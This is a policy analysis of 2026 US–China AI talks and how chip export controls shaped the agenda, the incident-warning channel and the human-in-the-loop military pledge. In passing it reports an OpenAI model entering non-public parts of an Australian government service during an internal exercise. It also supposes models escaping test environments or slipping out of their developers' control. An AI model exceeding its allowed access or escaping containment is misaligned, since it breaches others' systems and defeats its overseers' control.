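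The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track advanced AI chips after export, by checking their location or monitoring stocks, according to Faisal. Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If the requirement covers H200s, it would make diversion easier to detect, but it would also confirm the suspicions Chinese regulators raised about the H20.

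The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, so it would not change H200 licences. It would restrict sales of these machines to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. If the law slowed Huawei's production, Chinese developers would need imported chips more, and Beijing would find it harder to keep the H200 out.

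## How export controls shaped the AI dialogue

The Beijing summit led to US–China talks on the risks of AI, which began in New York in September 2026. By late November the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions. US officials kept chip export controls out of the talks. The controls probably did more to limit what the two sides discussed than to lead them to talk.

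### What came out of Beijing

Bessent spoke first, saying on 14 May that the two sides would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) described it as a protocol for best practices covering the most powerful models. Non-state actors include criminals and terrorists but not armies or intelligence agencies, so the protocol would not have restricted either government's own use of AI.

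Trump was vaguer when reporters on the flight home asked him what kind of guardrails he and Xi had discussed. He answered, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. He added that they had "talked about possibly working together" on them. The two governments had no agreed list of guardrails, so it was unclear which ones he meant. In anonymous briefings, officials suggested that regular talks were under consideration, but there was no schedule or signed text.

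China then announced that the summit had produced an AI dialogue between the two governments, but did not say when it would begin. The following week, CSIS noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Bessent's protocol implied agreed practices for handling AI models, while the dialogue committed the two sides only to meet. The dialogue went ahead, but there is no public sign of a finished protocol.

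### From New York to Shenzhen

The first session took place on Sunday 20 September, four months after the summit. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, where they discussed trade and AI for about eight hours. Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

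The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents. Bessent defined an incident as something "that rises up to a national security level from AI" (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. The next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

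It accepted within the week. During Xi's visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

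China's foreign ministry called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The ministry did not adopt the new term, even if Xi had agreed to it. It said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November.

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.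 China's public summary did not mention testing or human control, so both may have been only American proposals at that point.

Neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. A recent case shows why Bessent's phrase "national security level" does not settle the threshold. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health-insurance statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. An American official might consider the intrusion minor, while a Chinese official might consider it serious because an American AI system had entered a foreign government's computers.

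It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue, and the governments may have counted it as the November exchange. If so, the exchange was only part of an hour-long meeting at which Trump also planned to raise Iran and farm exports (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

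BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, described the result as "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent was more specific the next day, but he was not consistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from one interview:

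- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is short for super intelligence)
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The broadest version would bar a drone from choosing a target without a person, while the narrowest would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation. Even the narrowest version goes beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement includes any known means of checking compliance.

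### The American lead as a reason to talk

On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. He added that this lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, Lawder reported. His remark is the main documented support for the idea that export controls helped bring about the dialogue, although he credited the lead rather than the controls.

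CSIS argues that restricting chips limits China's ability to train the most advanced models independently. On this view, Chinese models fall behind, and Beijing wants some say over technology it cannot match.

The controls may not affect the models that much, however. CSIS puts the American lead in models at months rather than years. One of its concerns is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's better one. The United States has accused Chinese companies of using this technique, which lets them copy some of what American developers learned with far more chips. The American lead in chips is longer. In November, Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

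Bessent's explanation of Beijing's motives is also weak evidence, because he was speaking for Washington and had a reason to credit American strength for the talks. That account makes them easier to defend to Americans who distrust any agreement with China on AI. The US also had the lead in 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva that produced little.

The wish to stay ahead has also made Washington less willing to agree to demanding terms. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Licensing H200 sales is hard to reconcile with that goal. If the American lead is what makes Beijing willing to negotiate, selling China up to 750,000 of the chips would weaken the American position. So far Beijing has refused most of them, which has protected that position.

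### Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks

The rival explanation is that an AI model prompted the talks. Shortly before the summit, the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose capabilities raised fears of cyberattacks, to a limited group of users. Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina that this release appeared to be at least partly behind the momentum for AI talks in the days before the summit.

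Lee writes that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms networks and logistics systems exposed. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thought Mythos had sharpened concerns in Washington and Beijing about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over AI.

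Both accounts are analysts' inferences, and neither quotes an official who attributes the talks to Mythos. But they explain the timing and subject of the talks better than the export controls do. The United States had restricted AI chips since 2022, and its most recent big change, the January rule, loosened the controls. A policy more than three years old does not explain why the two governments took up AI in May 2026. A protocol against non-state actors is also a natural response to a model that could help criminals break into computer networks. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York session that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents.

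Mythos does not fully explain the AI dialogue either, since the Geneva talks took place two years before its release. By September 2026, the alarm had also grown well beyond one model, and eNCA linked the New York session to rising fears that AI could wipe out humanity.

The two explanations also overlap. Mythos alarmed Beijing partly because it was an American model that Chinese companies could not use. A Chinese laboratory with as much computing power as Anthropic might have built a similar model. If export controls helped prevent that, they made Mythos more worrying to Beijing, although nobody can say how much of the gap between American and Chinese models they caused.

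### Keeping chips off the agenda

Greer had said that chip export controls did not come up at the Beijing meeting. In September, he said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were also excluded from the New York talks, Stanciuc reported. The exclusion is well documented, at least from the American side, but its effect on the dialogue has to be inferred.

Leaving chips out of the talks probably rules out the most ambitious kinds of agreement. To limit the size of training runs, for example, each government would have to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had and what they were used for. For China, that would include chips that companies had smuggled in or rented abroad, which Beijing would be unlikely to disclose while Washington was trying to cut off both. The negotiators are left with warnings, testing practices and statements of principle, which are easier to agree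 on but much harder to verify.

The talks began with misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. This would have been the easiest subject to agree on even if chips had been on the agenda, because neither government wants to limit its own hacking. When reporters asked Trump after the Beijing summit whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too", according to CSIS.

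The agenda also grew even though chips stayed off it. The Americans moved from misuse in May to incident warnings in September, and by November they were describing work on pre-release testing and military decisions.

It may even have helped, because Washington was unwilling to bargain over the controls and a dialogue that depended on settling them would probably have stalled. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about the Shenzhen meeting. He told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. The warning channel is the nearest equivalent in AI, since both governments benefit from it and neither has to give up chips or models.

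### Geneva and the complaint about chips

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration sent officials from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The ministry said afterwards that the Chinese side had taken a stern position on American restrictions against China in AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

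China's public accounts of the New York session contain no such complaint. Xinhua reported only that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). That sentence comes at the end of a report about trade, so it is weak evidence of what He Lifeng said there.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 may help explain the change. In 2024 China could say that Washington was denying Chinese companies advanced chips. By September 2026 Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s, and Beijing was keeping most of them out. A Chinese negotiator who demanded better access would have had to explain why Beijing was blocking chips that Washington had already licensed.

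Bessent used this point in November, when he cited "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" as they tried to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. His description is misleading, because Chinese companies had placed large orders but lacked permission to buy. Still, it shows how Washington can deflect a complaint about export controls by pointing to Beijing's refusal.

No Chinese official is known to have said that the refusal changed Beijing's position in the AI talks, and there is reason to doubt that it changed much. The H200 is only part of what China has objected to. Stanciuc calls the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "the thing Beijing has most consistently wanted reopened". Trivium China's view is that chips had become somewhat less urgent for Beijing. Both views can be correct if the equipment now matters more to Beijing than the chips.

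China may also have moved its complaint about export controls from the AI talks to its trade talks with the US. He Lifeng raised concerns about recent American trade curbs in a video call with Bessent in July, according to a headline in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats in Geneva had no trade talks in which to object to the controls, so they objected in the AI talks. He Lifeng and Bessent discuss trade all year and can keep the two subjects separate. This explains the silence about the controls in New York at least as well as the H200 does.

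### AI talks inside trade talks

The Chinese commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. The ministry listed several trade subjects of consensus, including tariff cuts and an extension of the truce, but no specific agreement on AI. It said follow-up work would continue in the same mechanism.

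| Office | Known part in the AI dialogue | Part in trade and chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Bessent leads the American side | Leads the trade talks; Bessent is to chair the Board of Investment |
| US Trade Representative | Greer took part in New York | Negotiates tariff cuts through the Board of Trade |
| US Commerce Department | None | Writes the chip controls and grants licences |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng | Leads the Chinese side | Leads the trade talks |
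| Chinese commerce ministry | Announced the first session | Negotiates tariff cuts; licenses rare-earth exports |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Described the September agreement; led the Chinese side in Geneva | None in these talks |
| NDRC | None | Rules on H200 purchases |

The economic officials run the dialogue, but the two governments have not said who will run the warning channel. A warning about an AI-driven cyberattack might need to reach the military or the intelligence agencies within minutes, so a finance ministry would be an odd choice to receive it.

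Having the same people handle AI and trade makes it easier to concede something on one to gain something on the other. Beijing could delay a session on AI to get a better deal on tariffs, or Washington could hold back a complaint about a Chinese model to protect soybean sales. The Trump administration did something similar in December 2025, when it paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. CSIS reports that officials feared sanctions would hurt the trade deal.

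There is no documented case yet of either side using the AI dialogue in this way, and the events of November count against the idea. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on rented computing on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. If Beijing closely linked the two subjects, that was an obvious moment to refuse an agreement on AI, but Bessent said Xi agreed to one. Bessent also said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, although he would have had little reason to say otherwise.

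Bessent is also poorly placed to offer chips in return for anything. The Commerce Department controls the licences, and he had said that Treasury and Lutnick disagreed on chip restrictions. After Shenzhen he played down the disagreement, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. Trump could make such an offer himself. China can link export controls to the trade talks more directly, because its commerce ministry takes part in the talks and decides on rare-earth exports.

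The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami. If they let the truce lapse, the dialogue would lose the meetings where it now takes place. The warning channel might continue if its staff work outside the trade mechanism, so the two governments have a practical reason to decide soon who will staff it.

### Distrust and the warning channel

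Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche suggested as a model the way American and Soviet leaders kept in touch during Cold War crises. But he argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

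Neither argument, as EconoTimes reports it, involves blaming the export controls. The clearest evidence of a connection is Lee's account that Chinese officials first reacted to Mythos by suspecting Washington of exaggerating a danger to justify keeping technology from China. Years of chip restrictions, which Washington also justified on security grounds, would make that suspicion natural. Chinese officials could treat an American warning about a dangerous model with the same suspicion.

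The controls also give Chinese officials a reason to withhold warnings. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model it had trained on rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, a useful warning would describe what the model could do, and American officials would want to know how the laboratory had built it. Under the November rule on remote access, BIS could use the answer to cut off the data centre. The laboratory would therefore have a motive to hide the incident from its own government, which would have the same motive to hide it from Washington.

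American officials have their own reasons for distrust, which have little to do with chips and would remain without the export controls. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said cyberattackers were using them, and US agencies have found Chinese state hackers inside American infrastructure.

Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, which would avoid part of the problem the controls create. A laboratory can describe how a model escaped its test environment and how engineers stopped it without disclosing which chips trained it.
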